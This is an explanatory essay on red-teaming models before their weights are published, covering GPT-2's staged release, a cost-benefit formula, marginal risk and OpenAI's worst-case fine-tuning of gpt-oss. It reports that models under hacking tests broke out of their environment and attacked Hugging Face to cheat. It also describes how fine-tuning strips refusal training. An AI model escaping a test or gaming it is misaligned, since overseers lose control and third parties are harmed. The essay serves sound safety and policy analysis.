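# Red-teaming AI models before their weights are published, and whether publication can be undone

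## What changes when a model's weights are published

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone may download. The weights are the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves, and anyone who has them can run the model. A more familiar kind is the hosted model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, which stays on its provider's servers and is used through a website or programming interface.

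Developers of both hosted models and models with published weights do red-teaming, in which people or programs act as adversaries and try to make a model do harm. The timing matters more when the weights are published, because a fault found afterward will also be in copies on machines the developer knows nothing about. With a hosted model, the developer can respond to a fault found after launch by changing what its servers run.

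### What a downloaded copy allows

A language model turns text into numbers, passes them through many layers of arithmetic in which the weights are the multipliers, and produces a probability for each word that might come next. Training adjusts the weights gradually to improve these predictions. OpenAI trained GPT-2, a 2019 model with about 1.5 billion weights, on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. Using the trained model requires only the weights and a fairly short program, so a developer can publish both and still keep the training data and training code private.

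Anyone can download Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, but few people can run it at home. Its 405 billion weights, at one byte each, take up 405 gigabytes of memory, more than any single graphics chip has. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) put the minimum at eight Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $200,000 before servers and electricity. Renting the chips by the hour avoids most of the upfront cost. A small version of DeepSeek's R1 model, with 8 billion weights, can also be downloaded and runs on a personal computer.

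The holder of a copy can also change it. Fine-tuning continues the training on a new and much smaller set of examples, and variants that need less computation adjust only a small set of numbers. People also merge the weights of two models, compress a model to fit on weaker hardware, or connect it to a search engine and other software. They can then put the result online for others, who may alter it again. Providers of hosted models may permit some of this, and several sell fine-tuning as a service, but the customer then has to send the training examples to the provider.

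### Filter, monitor, ban, patch, withdraw

Every request to a hosted model goes through machines the provider controls. That gives the provider five powers, and publication weakens all of them.

| Power | Hosted model | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | The provider screens requests and answers and blocks harmful ones | The developer can supply a filter with the weights, and anyone who runs a copy can switch it off |
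| Monitor | The provider can look for signs of misuse across all its users | The developer cannot see what happens on other people's machines |
| Ban | The provider closes the accounts of abusers | A private copy needs no account, so only the terms of use remain |
| Patch | The provider replaces the model for every user at once | The developer can publish a better version, and old copies go on working |
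| Withdraw | The provider switches the model off | The developer can stop its own downloads, and existing copies stay in circulation |

Filters, monitoring and account bans are known as service-level safeguards. They are part of the service, so someone who downloads the weights does not get them.

The last two rows make testing before release so important. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases from 2025. In April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. In August, it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people were soon downloading more than 3 million times a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. If a similar fault had turned up in that model,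 OpenAI could have posted a corrected version and asked people to switch, but it could not have replaced the copies they had already downloaded.

After publication, a filter that ships with the weights still protects people who have no wish to remove it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* describes such filters as useful against accidents and unsophisticated misuse. The institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also thinks that halting downloads can slow a model's spread and that releasing a safer replacement can make the old model obsolete sooner. But it says a developer cannot roll back a model once the weights are out.

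The two kinds are also closer in everyday use than they look in the table. Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company, which can filter content and ban users like any other provider. But once the weights are published, anyone willing to pay for the hardware can run the model without such a company.

### What a model will do and what it can be made to do

Developers train a language model in two broad phases. The first is a very long training run on text, which gives the model most of its knowledge. The second, post-training, includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and the training process rewards the better ones. Refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests, is part of post-training.

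Refusal training changes how a model responds but leaves most of what it learned earlier in place. If a tester asks a model how to culture a dangerous pathogen and it refuses, the tester cannot tell from the refusal alone whether the model has nothing useful to offer or would give a competent answer if it did not refuse.

To find out the most a model can do, testers have to try to draw it out, which is called elicitation. The simplest method is prompting, such as rewording a request or wrapping it in a story. Testers can also give the model tools or more time to reason, and if they have access to the weights, they can train it further. According to the UK AI Security Institute, testers who only send inputs and read outputs learn how the model behaves as it stands, while auditors with full access to the weights can estimate the worst that someone could turn it into.

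For a hosted model, the first measurement covers much of what matters, because the public uses the model with its refusals and the provider's filters in place. It doesn't cover everything, since cleverly worded prompts get past refusals in hosted models too, and researchers have broken the safeguards of some through their fine-tuning services. For an open-weight model, it covers much less. The institute reports that a few dozen training examples can undo, within minutes, current methods of fine-tuning a model to suppress harmful abilities. In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper invited fellow safety researchers to search Hugging Face for "uncensored" and "abliterated", which turned up some 7,000 models that people had altered specifically to remove the safeguards.

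Even thorough elicitation gives only a lower bound on a model's abilities, because someone may later use a better method to draw out a dangerous ability that testers missed. Casper and colleagues point to cases in which a little fine-tuning and longer reasoning raised a model well above its advertised performance. A provider can respond to such a discovery if the model is hosted, but once the weights are published, the estimate made before release has to hold for as long as people use the copies.

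### GPT-2 and the first staged release

The argument over when to publish weights goes back to February 2019, when OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* announced GPT-2 and the decision to withhold the full model. The company feared that people would use it to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and mass-produce spam, phishing messages and abusive posts. It published a version with 124 million weights, less than a tenth of the full size, and said the decision was an experiment and might be wrong. It conceded that other researchers could build the same thing, but said that withholding the model would limit how many did so at first and leave time for discussion.

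Many researchers disliked OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model, since sharing trained models was the custom. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, written the day after the announcement, described the reaction among academic language researchers as largely negative. Some of them thought the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it. Opinion was still split in August, when MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reported that some had seen the decision as a smart precaution and others as a publicity stunt.

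OpenAI responded with a staged release, widening access step by step. A version with 355 million weights followed in May and one with 774 million in August. Meanwhile, outside partners worked with the larger versions under legal agreements or through a secure interface. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes the arrangement and its results. In a test close to those now run on open-weight models, a group at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist and anarchist material and found that it could produce propaganda for each ideology. Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found the model's text. The 355-million version scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI treated the small increase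 between the last two as a reason to release the full model.

By then others had replicated GPT-2. OpenAI wrote in August that it had spoken with more than five groups that had done so. Two master's students at Brown University with no experience in language modelling rebuilt the training data from links on Reddit and trained a full-size model with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues published the weights and argued in *OpenGPT-2* that so many people could do the same that delay protected little, and that models of this kind were the best available tool for detecting machine-written text. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, also replicated the model and planned to publish it, but decided against it after talking to other researchers.

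OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November 2019, nine months after announcing it, and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". This is limited reassurance, because the monitoring covered public forums, where the company found talk of misuse but no working tools. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that states and sophisticated criminals would be much harder to observe. The episode also doesn't show whether the caution was needed, since GPT-2's text often became incoherent and the model may have been too weak to do much damage, whoever used it.

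The stages did not make any single release reversible, either, but they gave OpenAI information about the next, larger model before it posted those weights. Developers can now offer a model as a hosted service first and publish the same weights later, which lets them watch real use while they still have all five powers. This depends on keeping the weights secure in between. Stability AI tried it in 2022 with the image generator Stable Diffusion, and according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release.

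### Who publishes weights now, and what people gain from it

Most of the strongest open-weight models now come from China. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, lists GLM, Kimi, DeepSeek and Qwen. They trail the best hosted models by months. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, and Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December.

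The people who worry most about open-weight models tend to value them too. Casper said in a talk that it is hard to overstate how much good these models do by spreading power and enabling safety research. A researcher with the weights can look inside a model, alter it and see what changes, and others can repeat the experiment on the same version. DeepSeek's R1, for instance, let independent groups do safety research on a model near the frontier without a company's permission.

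A hospital or law firm is more likely to choose a downloadable model for privacy, because it can run the model on its own machines without sending confidential records to an outside provider. The provider of a hosted model can also change it, raise its price or retire it, while a business that has built its work around a downloaded version can keep that version for as long as it likes and fine-tune it without restriction.

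Lower cost is a less consistent benefit of open weights. A 2025 comparison by Solaiman and colleagues listed the price of a million tokens (word fragments) of output from four leading models. The open-weight models cost $1.10 (DeepSeek v3) and $16 (Llama 3.1 405B), while the hosted models cost $15 (Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and $30 (OpenAI's GPT-4).

Publishing weights also affects who controls the technology. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026), written by an employee of the AI company Reflection, reports that three providers account for about 88% of US enterprises' use of AI through programming interfaces. In July 2026, 32 technology companies and industry bodies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, urged US policymakers not to restrict open weights prematurely. According to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations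 urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), they argued that a few closed models would become single points of failure, and that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers'. Several of the signatories sell the chips and computing that open-weight models run on. Still, the group acknowledged that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", including that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

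The two sides agree on more than the public debate suggests, but they still dispute three claims. Advocates of early testing hold that red-teaming before release is the only way to learn in time what a model can do, and that nobody can reverse the publication of weights. Defenders of open release reply that little is lost by publishing them, because the data the model learned from was already public.

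## The argument for testing first and the reply that the data is already public

The case for red-teaming a model before publishing its weights rests on four premises.

1. A new model may be able to help people do serious harm, and its developer can't be sure without checking.
2. If the model is dangerous, publishing it will lead to harm that would not otherwise have happened.
3. Nobody can take the weights back, so discovering the danger later does little good.
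4. Red-teaming is the only way to discover it earlier.

The conclusion is that developers should test first and hold back any model that fails. This doesn't quite follow from the premises, because testing takes time, misses some dangerous models, and wrongly flags some harmless ones. Testing is worth doing only if the harm it prevents outweighs these drawbacks, and a formula makes that comparison easier.

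### Publishing at once compared with testing first

Suppose a developer has finished a model and could publish the weights today. The expected value of doing so is the benefit minus the expected harm:

**Publish at once:** B − p·m·H·(1 − r)

Alternatively, the developer could test the model and publish only if it passes:

**Test first:** B·[p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)] − p(1 − s)·m·H·(1 − r) − c

The values below are invented to show how the formula works. They are not estimates for any real model, and the units are arbitrary.

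| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| B | Benefit of publishing the model | 30 |
| p | Chance that the model is dangerous | 0.05 |
| H | Harm people would do with a dangerous model | 1,000 |
| m | Share of that harm that would not have happened without this release | 1 |
| r | Share of the harm that withdrawing the model would prevent | 0 |
| s | Chance that the test catches a dangerous model | 0.7 |
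| f | Chance that the test wrongly flags a harmless one | 0.1 |
| c | Cost of the delay | 2 |

The part in square brackets is the chance that the model passes the test, which is the sum of the chance that it is dangerous but passes (0.015) and the chance that it is harmless and passes (0.855). With an 87% chance of publishing, the expected benefit is 26.1. Testing reduces the expected harm from 50 to 15. Subtracting that 15, and 2 for the delay, leaves an expected net benefit of 9.1. Publishing at once would give 30 − 50, or −20.

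Changing either m or r can reverse the result:

| Assumption | Publish at once | Test first |
|---|---|---|
| All the harm is new and nobody can withdraw the weights (m = 1, r = 0) | −20 | 9.1 |
| Withdrawal would prevent 90% of the harm (m = 1, r = 0.9) | 25 | 22.6 |
| Only 2% of the harm is new (m = 0.02, r = 0) | 29 | 23.8 |

One disputed claim is about how much red-teaming reveals in time (s), and another is about whether anyone can undo publication (r). The third, the reply that the data was already public, is an argument that m is small.

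Because the formula multiplies m by (1 − r), a defender of open release can combine two partly successful arguments. With the other numbers unchanged, testing first is better only if m·(1 − r) is above about 0.17. If 60% of the harm would have happened anyway and withdrawal would prevent 60% of the rest, the product is 0.16 and publishing at once is slightly better, though neither point would have been enough alone.

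When all the harm is new and permanent, a test needs to catch only a little over 10% of dangerous models for testing first to beat publishing at once. It has to catch about 51% to beat never publishing, which has a value of zero. So a developer who publishes because a model passed a weak test can do worse than one who keeps the weights private.

The formula is crude because it treats danger as all or nothing and assumes that a model that fails testing brings no benefit, when the developer might retrain it or offer it as a hosted service. Counting those benefits would strengthen the case for testing.

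### The economics of choices that cannot be undone

Economists studied this kind of decision in the 1970s, in work about land use. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) examines whether to develop natural land when information about the consequences will arrive later. *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) examines a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

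The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, illustrates the reason with a forest whose owner can clear it for farming now or wait one period to learn how valuable it is. If the forest turns out to be very valuable, keeping it gives a total of 320, and clearing it after the wait gives 140. If it turns out to be less valuable, keeping it gives 60, and clearing it still gives 140. An owner who waits can therefore get 320 in the first case and 140 in the second. An owner who clears the forest today loses the chance of 320, and one who commits to keeping it forever gets only 60 in the second case. Economists call the gain from waiting and learning the quasi-option value.

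The release decision has the same structure. With the invented numbers, the developer's best choice without a test is never to publish, which has a value of 0. With the test, the expected value is 11.1 before subtracting any loss from the delay. This is the quasi-option value, and also the largest loss from delay that the developer should accept. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, describes a precautionary principle along these lines, in which people pay a premium to stay flexible while they gather information.

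The OECD notes that waiting gains nothing if it cannot resolve the uncertainty. Waiting also gains nothing if the answer would not change the decision, as in the second and third rows of the table. A failed test raises the chance that the model is dangerous from 5% to about 27%. If all the harm is new and permanent, publishing after a failed test has an expected harm of 269, compared with a benefit of 30. If only 2% of the harm is new, the expected harm is about 5. If withdrawal prevents 90% of the harm, it is about 27. Both figures are below the benefit, so the developer should publish even a model that fails and has no reason to test it.

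So irreversibility alone is not a reason to withhold a model. Arrow and Fisher made the same point about land. In a passage quoted in *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985), they wrote that irreversibility reduces the benefits of acting, which are then "balanced against costs in the usual way". Delay can also do permanent damage. The OECD gives the example of global warming, which continues while governments wait for better science. If withholding a model leaves software defenders without a tool they need, some of the resulting break-ins will be just as hard to undo and should be counted in c.

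A harder problem for the testing argument is that some information may come only from acting. Fisher and Hanemann note that biologists can study the medicinal properties of plants without clearing the forest, but an oil company may have to drill to find out whether there is oil. If only development produces the information, the case for some development is stronger. Red-teaming resembles the plant research, but finding out what thousands of strangers will do with a model's weights is more like drilling. Defenders of open release can fairly say that some faults will be found only after many outsiders have had a copy.

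How much this helps them depends on how much a developer must release to learn it. An oil company can start with a few exploratory wells, and a developer can start by publishing a smaller model or sharing the large one with selected outside groups, as OpenAI did with GPT-2.

### Is red-teaming the only way to learn in time?

Developers have at least three other sources of information before they publish.

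Developers can forecast a model's abilities from smaller models, which they often train first anyway. In the Cornell credibility test of GPT-2, the score rose more than three times as much from the 355-million-parameter version to the 774-million one as from there to the full model, although each step roughly doubled the size. A forecast based on the first step would have correctly predicted an increase but overestimated it. Overestimating is the safer error, but a forecast could underestimate an ability that small models lack entirely. Forecasting also still requires someone to red-team the small models.

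Another source is experience with similar models already in use. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute found that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier, depending on the measure (Uren, 2026, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*). So by the time a developer publishes weights, the public has often been using a hosted model of similar ability for months. If little harm has been reported in that time, that is some evidence that p is low. But the hosted models had their refusals and filters in place. It is also difficult to establish that two models are similar, since companies struggle to assess even their own (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*). When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections, it was still working out whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them.

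Developers can also host a model first and publish the weights later. Moonshot, a Chinese company, launched Kimi K3 this way in mid-July 2026 and said it would publish the weights on 27 July. About ten days is enough to catch obvious faults, and a longer interval would reveal more about how ordinary customers use a model. Hosting reveals much less about deliberate misuse, because someone who wants to use the model without supervision has good reason to wait for the download.

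So the word "only" is too strong. A developer can learn a lot about a model's general ability without attacking that model. The claim is more convincing when limited to what people could make the new model do after removing its refusals and training it further. Small models, competitors' models and hosted use give only indirect evidence about that. Before publication, direct evidence must come from experiments on the new weights.

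### What it means for the data to be public

One reply is that publishing a model's weights does little harm because language models learn from text that is already public. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told TIME that a large language model is trained on more or less all the text on the public internet, typically about 10 trillion tokens. He was comparing this with how much a small child takes in, not defending the release of weights. But if this is true, a wrongdoer who downloads a model gets an indirect version of pages they could already find by searching.

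In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) make a careful version of this reply about biological weapons. They accept that open-weight models can give accurate information about pathogens that could cause pandemics, but the same information is on the internet. They strengthen the reply considerably by adding that information may not be the main obstacle to such an attack. If the later stages are the difficult part, a model that explains the science more clearly changes little, and society can put its defenses at those stages. They cite two early trials in which a language model did not significantly increase access to the relevant information compared with the internet.

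If the reply means only that the facts are public, it is mostly true of scientific knowledge, but it does not settle how much a model adds. Published facts are scattered among thousands of documents, many of them wrong or written for specialists. Someone who follows a published procedure and gets a bad result can't ask the paper which step failed and has to work it out.

A stronger version of the reply is that the skill of combining the facts is public too. Textbooks, courses and forums do teach it, but learning it takes a person years, and a model that can diagnose a failed experiment from a description saves the user much of that time. This version holds only if models help beginners little more than a search engine does, and only trials with people can provide evidence of that.

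An incident in July 2026 makes it hard to believe the last possibility, that the labor of reading, sorting and coding is already cheap enough for anyone who wants it done. While OpenAI was testing some of its models for hacking ability, they broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face to cheat on the test. Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack with hosted models, but the models' safeguards interfered, so it ran the Chinese open-weight model GLM 5.2 on its own hardware. Uren recounts that the company worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days.

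Hugging Face already had all the information in its own logs, so the model contributed only labor. *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (Ng, 2026) presents the episode as a clear example of open models making cyber defense easier, which seems right as far as it goes. But if a model's labor was that useful to the defender, it is hard to argue that similar labor would be almost useless to an attacker. Attackers also have fewer alternatives, because honest specialists will refuse to help them and providers of hosted models can close their accounts.

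The public-data reply also leaves out the cost of training a working model on that text. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that training Meta's Llama 2 series cost about $6 million, based on 3.3 million hours of chip time at the cloud prices of February 2024. A person with all of the same text but no such budget couldn't train Llama 2. Publishing the weights gives them the result of that computation for free, which is a large part of why open weights are valuable.

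Finally, outsiders often can't check that the training data was public, because few open models come with it, as Kapoor and colleagues note. A company may have used licensed books, examples that it paid specialists to write, or distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. A White House official accused Moonshot of distilling American models on a large scale, but Dean Ball of OpenAI and the researcher Nathan Lambert doubted that distillation explained most of Kimi K3's performance.

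The reply could still be right. The data having been public is a reason to suspect that m is small for some kinds of harm, but someone then has to measure m.

### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues offer a method for doing so. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what people can already do with existing models, the internet and other tools. In the formula it corresponds to m·H, the harm left after subtracting what would have happened anyway. One of their examples, fake sexual images of real people, shows how their six-step framework works.

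1. *Identify the threat.* Individuals or online groups make sexual images of people they know or of public figures, without consent.
2. *Establish the existing risk.* People were already doing this with Photoshop and face-swapping tools, and one Telegram bot produced more than 100,000 such images.
3. *Establish the existing defenses.* Platforms can take the images down, and a nonprofit coordinates removal across several of them.
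4. *Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.* People can fine-tune an open image generator on one particular person, and after that even a beginner can use it. Real victims have already suffered from this.
5. *Ask how easily society could defend against the added risk.* The models run on a laptop or a phone, so stopping their spread is generally not feasible. Cracking down on versions made for this purpose is.
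6. *State the uncertainties and assumptions.* Even if future models have robust safeguards, people will go on misusing the ones already released.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk here was considerable. They concluded that it was low for software that finds security flaws automatically, since attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the models as well. They reached the second conclusion in February 2024, on the stated assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. That assessment needs redoing for models that can carry out tens of thousands of actions on their own.

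They also applied the framework to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of the analyses incomplete. They concluded only that incomplete studies are not enough to demonstrate added risk, though this finding is sometimes taken to mean that open models are safe. They acknowledged that the framework doesn't weigh benefits against risks, so it can't be used to decide whether to release a model, and that it doesn't cover dangers nobody has thought of.

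The main difficulty is that each release changes what people can already do. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a baseline fixed before modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, from one that includes the most dangerous models already available. Under the second baseline, every new model can look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of a catastrophic attack in any year is 1% with 2023 technology. Developers agree to publish a model only if it adds no more than 0.2 percentage points to the risk from models already out. Ten releases follow, each adding exactly 0.2 points. Every developer has kept to the rule, yet the yearly risk has tripled to 3%. If they had instead agreed to stay within 0.5 points of the 2023 level, the third release would have broken the limit.

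Open weights make this worse than hosted models do. A provider that regrets weakening a hosted model's safeguards can restore them, which lowers the baseline again. Nobody can withdraw published weights, so the baseline mostly goes up, and each release makes it easier to argue that the next one adds little.

There is still a reasonable case for the moving baseline. If people can already download an equally dangerous model, withholding another may prevent very little harm and still deprive them of the benefits. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that a fixed standard could hold back careful developers while others go ahead with weaker safeguards, but it also warns that a moving one allows "risk creep". Williams and colleagues point out that total risk is very hard to estimate because catastrophes are rare, whereas comparing two models is at least feasible.

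Williams and colleagues then argue that a second dangerous model adds no risk of misuse only if wrongdoers know about the first one, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both together. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold, because models with different strengths can be more useful in combination. They also observe that other industries rarely reason this way, since an airline, for example, would have trouble persuading a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor had killed more passengers.

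Marginal risk also depends on whether the baseline includes models that do not exist yet. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) favors using marginal risk where AI worsens an existing danger, but warns against counting models that competitors are expected to release. If those models counted, each company could behave recklessly because it expected the others to. The paper also recommends stating the increase in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would kill far more people than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks.

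### The dispute of July 2026

These arguments became a public dispute after Kimi K3 came close to the best American models and US officials began discussing sanctions on Chinese developers. On 24 July, a group of companies published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), the letter defending open weights mentioned in the previous section. *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (Constantin, 2026) counted 25 signatories on the first day, with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic absent. OpenAI and Google joined over the weekend, and *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) put the total at 235 by 2 August.

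The signatories do not dispute that publication is permanent. They write that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control". They argue that the benefits of publication are large and that closed models are riskier than they look, partly because outsiders can't see when closed models fail. They do not rely on the reply that the data is already public. They support red-teaming and ask for "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms".

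The signatories differ most from the advocates of testing first over that last phrase. There may be little disagreement if it includes harms demonstrated in a test. But if it means only harms that have already happened, protection will come after the weights are out and, by the signatories' own account, beyond control. At least one signatory had been more cautious a year earlier, when Fortune (2025) reported Mark Zuckerberg's statement that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" as AI approached superintelligence.

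On 27 July, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied to critics who had accused the company of wanting a ban on open weights to protect its business. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated one, and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". Amodei also argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because terrorists and criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

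Amodei instead wants mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. Whether open models are more dangerous should "emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance". The testing would have to be global to be effective, and Amodei thinks China might agree to some of it because it also has an interest in preventing biological attacks.

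The two documents disagree most directly about who gains from wide access. The signatories argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Amodei thinks wide access could instead favor attackers in biology, where a capable model might help someone weaponize a virus quickly with widely available materials, while a defense would take years even in the best case. Both could be right, since a software company can patch a flaw in days but nobody can vaccinate a population that fast. This difference is another reason to estimate m and H separately for each kind of harm instead of once for open models in general.

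Both sides also have money at stake. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* noted that companies selling access to closed models would gain from closer scrutiny of open ones, and reported White House adviser David Sacks's charge that this could amount to regulatory capture. Ng made a similar accusation, and compared a model to a hammer, whose effects depend more on the user than on the manufacturer. Applying the same testing requirements to closed models would answer part of the complaint, though large companies can afford tests more easily than small ones.

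The programmer Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the Redis database and writes as antirez, replied to Amodei. Sanfilippo thinks AI may soon be very dangerous, but that open-weight models are the mildest of its risks. He thinks the first serious accident will probably happen inside a closed laboratory, while staff are testing a new model that turns out to be more powerful than they expected. By the time a developer publishes weights, the model has been tested, and hosted models of similar ability have been in use for some time.

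The attack on Hugging Face is good evidence for part of this, because it happened during a test in which OpenAI had switched off the safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The formula has no term for harm caused by testing itself, and it should have one, particularly for models that can act on their own. Still, the worst accident may not happen in the same setting as the first. Sanfilippo's reassurance about open models also depends on developers having tested them, so it supports testing first as much as publishing.

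Sanfilippo also suggests that once models become dangerous enough in certain branches of science, developers could train open models without those branches, and considers this strong protection. This is in tension with the reply that the data is already public. The omitted papers would still be on the internet, so leaving them out protects people only if a model trained on them offers more than the papers do.

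Sanfilippo's strongest point is about leaks. A closed model is a few terabytes of data, and one person with access and bad intentions could make it as public as an open one. In the formula, a model that fails its test does no harm, which is true only if the developer keeps the weights secure. With the original numbers, if 10% of the dangerous models held back after a failed test leaked and did as much damage as published ones, the value of testing first would fall from 9.1 to 5.6. More than 80% would have to leak before publishing at once became the better choice.

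## Experiments that train a model to be as dangerous as possible before release

When OpenAI gave gpt-oss-120b a set of written questions about creating biological threats, the model scored zero because it refused to answer. The benchmark for human experts was about 20%. OpenAI then trained a private copy that would answer, and it scored higher than the experts. A red team that tested only the finished model would have missed this ability.

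Anyone who has a model's weights can remove its refusal training quickly and cheaply, so a refusal rate is a poor measure of what a determined attacker could get. Yet Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that the developers of other recent open models had estimated possible harm by reporting refusal rates. To do better, a developer can try to make the safeguards harder to remove, or can remove them and measure what the model can do without them.

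### Safeguards built to resist tampering

Researchers have tried several ways of making safeguards survive fine-tuning. Some simulate an attacker during training and adjust the model so that the simulated attack works less well. Others try to make a trained model forget a subject, which is called machine unlearning. A few have proposed teaching a model false beliefs about a hazardous procedure, so that its answer would be wrong even if the model complied, but so far the false beliefs don't reliably persist when someone asks in a different way.

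Casper and colleagues found that researchers who propose one of these defenses often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of rounds of hostile fine-tuning. When other researchers attack these defenses, the best last several hundred rounds, except for a few that hold out longer but tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. One likely reason the defenses do worse in outside tests is that developers train against a narrow range of attacks, and a model that resists one kind can fail against another.

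*TamperBench* (2026) is an attempt to make such claims comparable. It runs nine tampering attacks against 21 open-weight models, including some with added defenses. Work on better defenses continues, for example in *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026).

Even a large improvement might not stop many attackers. Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of rounds of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, although they are unsure how hard it would be to find suitable training data. In their view, enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so a defense can only make the work onerous. That would still deter some people, but a developer deciding whether to publish should assume that someone will remove the safeguards.

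Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute rate audits with full access to the weights as one of the two most important techniques for managing open-weight models, along with choosing the training data. They call tests after hostile fine-tuning a crucial step before release. In worst-case fine-tuning, the developer trains a private copy of the model to be as dangerous as possible, measures how dangerous it becomes, and keeps that copy secure. When Casper and colleagues surveyed the field, they knew of only one leading open-weight model with published results from this kind of test, gpt-oss.

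### The delay of July 2025 and the question OpenAI asked

OpenAI had planned to publish its open model in mid-July 2025, but on 11 July its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a delay. BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again* noted that it was not the first. Altman said the company needed time for more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas, because "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back" (Gizmodo, 2025). Aidan Clark of OpenAI also said that the model "can't be deprecated", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025).

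The weights came out on 5 August, about three weeks later than planned, together with the study by Wallace and colleagues. Altman did not name the extra tests in his announcement, so it isn't clear how much of the delay was due to this study. In any case, three weeks is a short delay for a decision that nobody can reverse.

Under OpenAI's internal rules, the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the danger level called High in biology if it gives a novice meaningful help, beyond what the novice could otherwise get, in creating a known biological threat. The company wanted to know whether an attacker could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to reach High in biology or cybersecurity, and whether publishing the model would advance what people could already do with open models. The framework also covers a third danger, AI that speeds up AI research, but Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune for it because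 they thought the model was far from High in that area and that a little more training would not change this.

The OpenAI team imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training software, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. This attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train gpt-oss much further. To simulate the attack, the team trained a nearly final version of gpt-oss-120b with the reinforcement learning tools OpenAI used for its best reasoning models.

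The imagined attacker's budget is generous, roughly equal to the cost of the training run that produced the model. OpenAI's original run took 2.1 million H100 chip-hours, which would cost about $4 million at an illustrative $2 per chip-hour.

### Biology: good at answering questions, weaker at fixing experiments

The team first trained a copy of the model until it almost never refused, and checked that it had kept its general abilities. They then trained it further on biology tasks, with access to a web browser. Four of the tests they ran on the resulting model have scores from human experts. Most of the expert scores below come from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

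| Test | What it covers | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers on five stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above the experts, below o3 |
| Tacit Knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on know-how that is hard to find in print | 63% (80th percentile), 80% (consensus) | Between the two expert scores, about level with o3 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 42% (median) | Below the experts and o3 |
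| TroubleshootingBench | Finding errors in 52 procedures that are not online | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below the experts and o3 |

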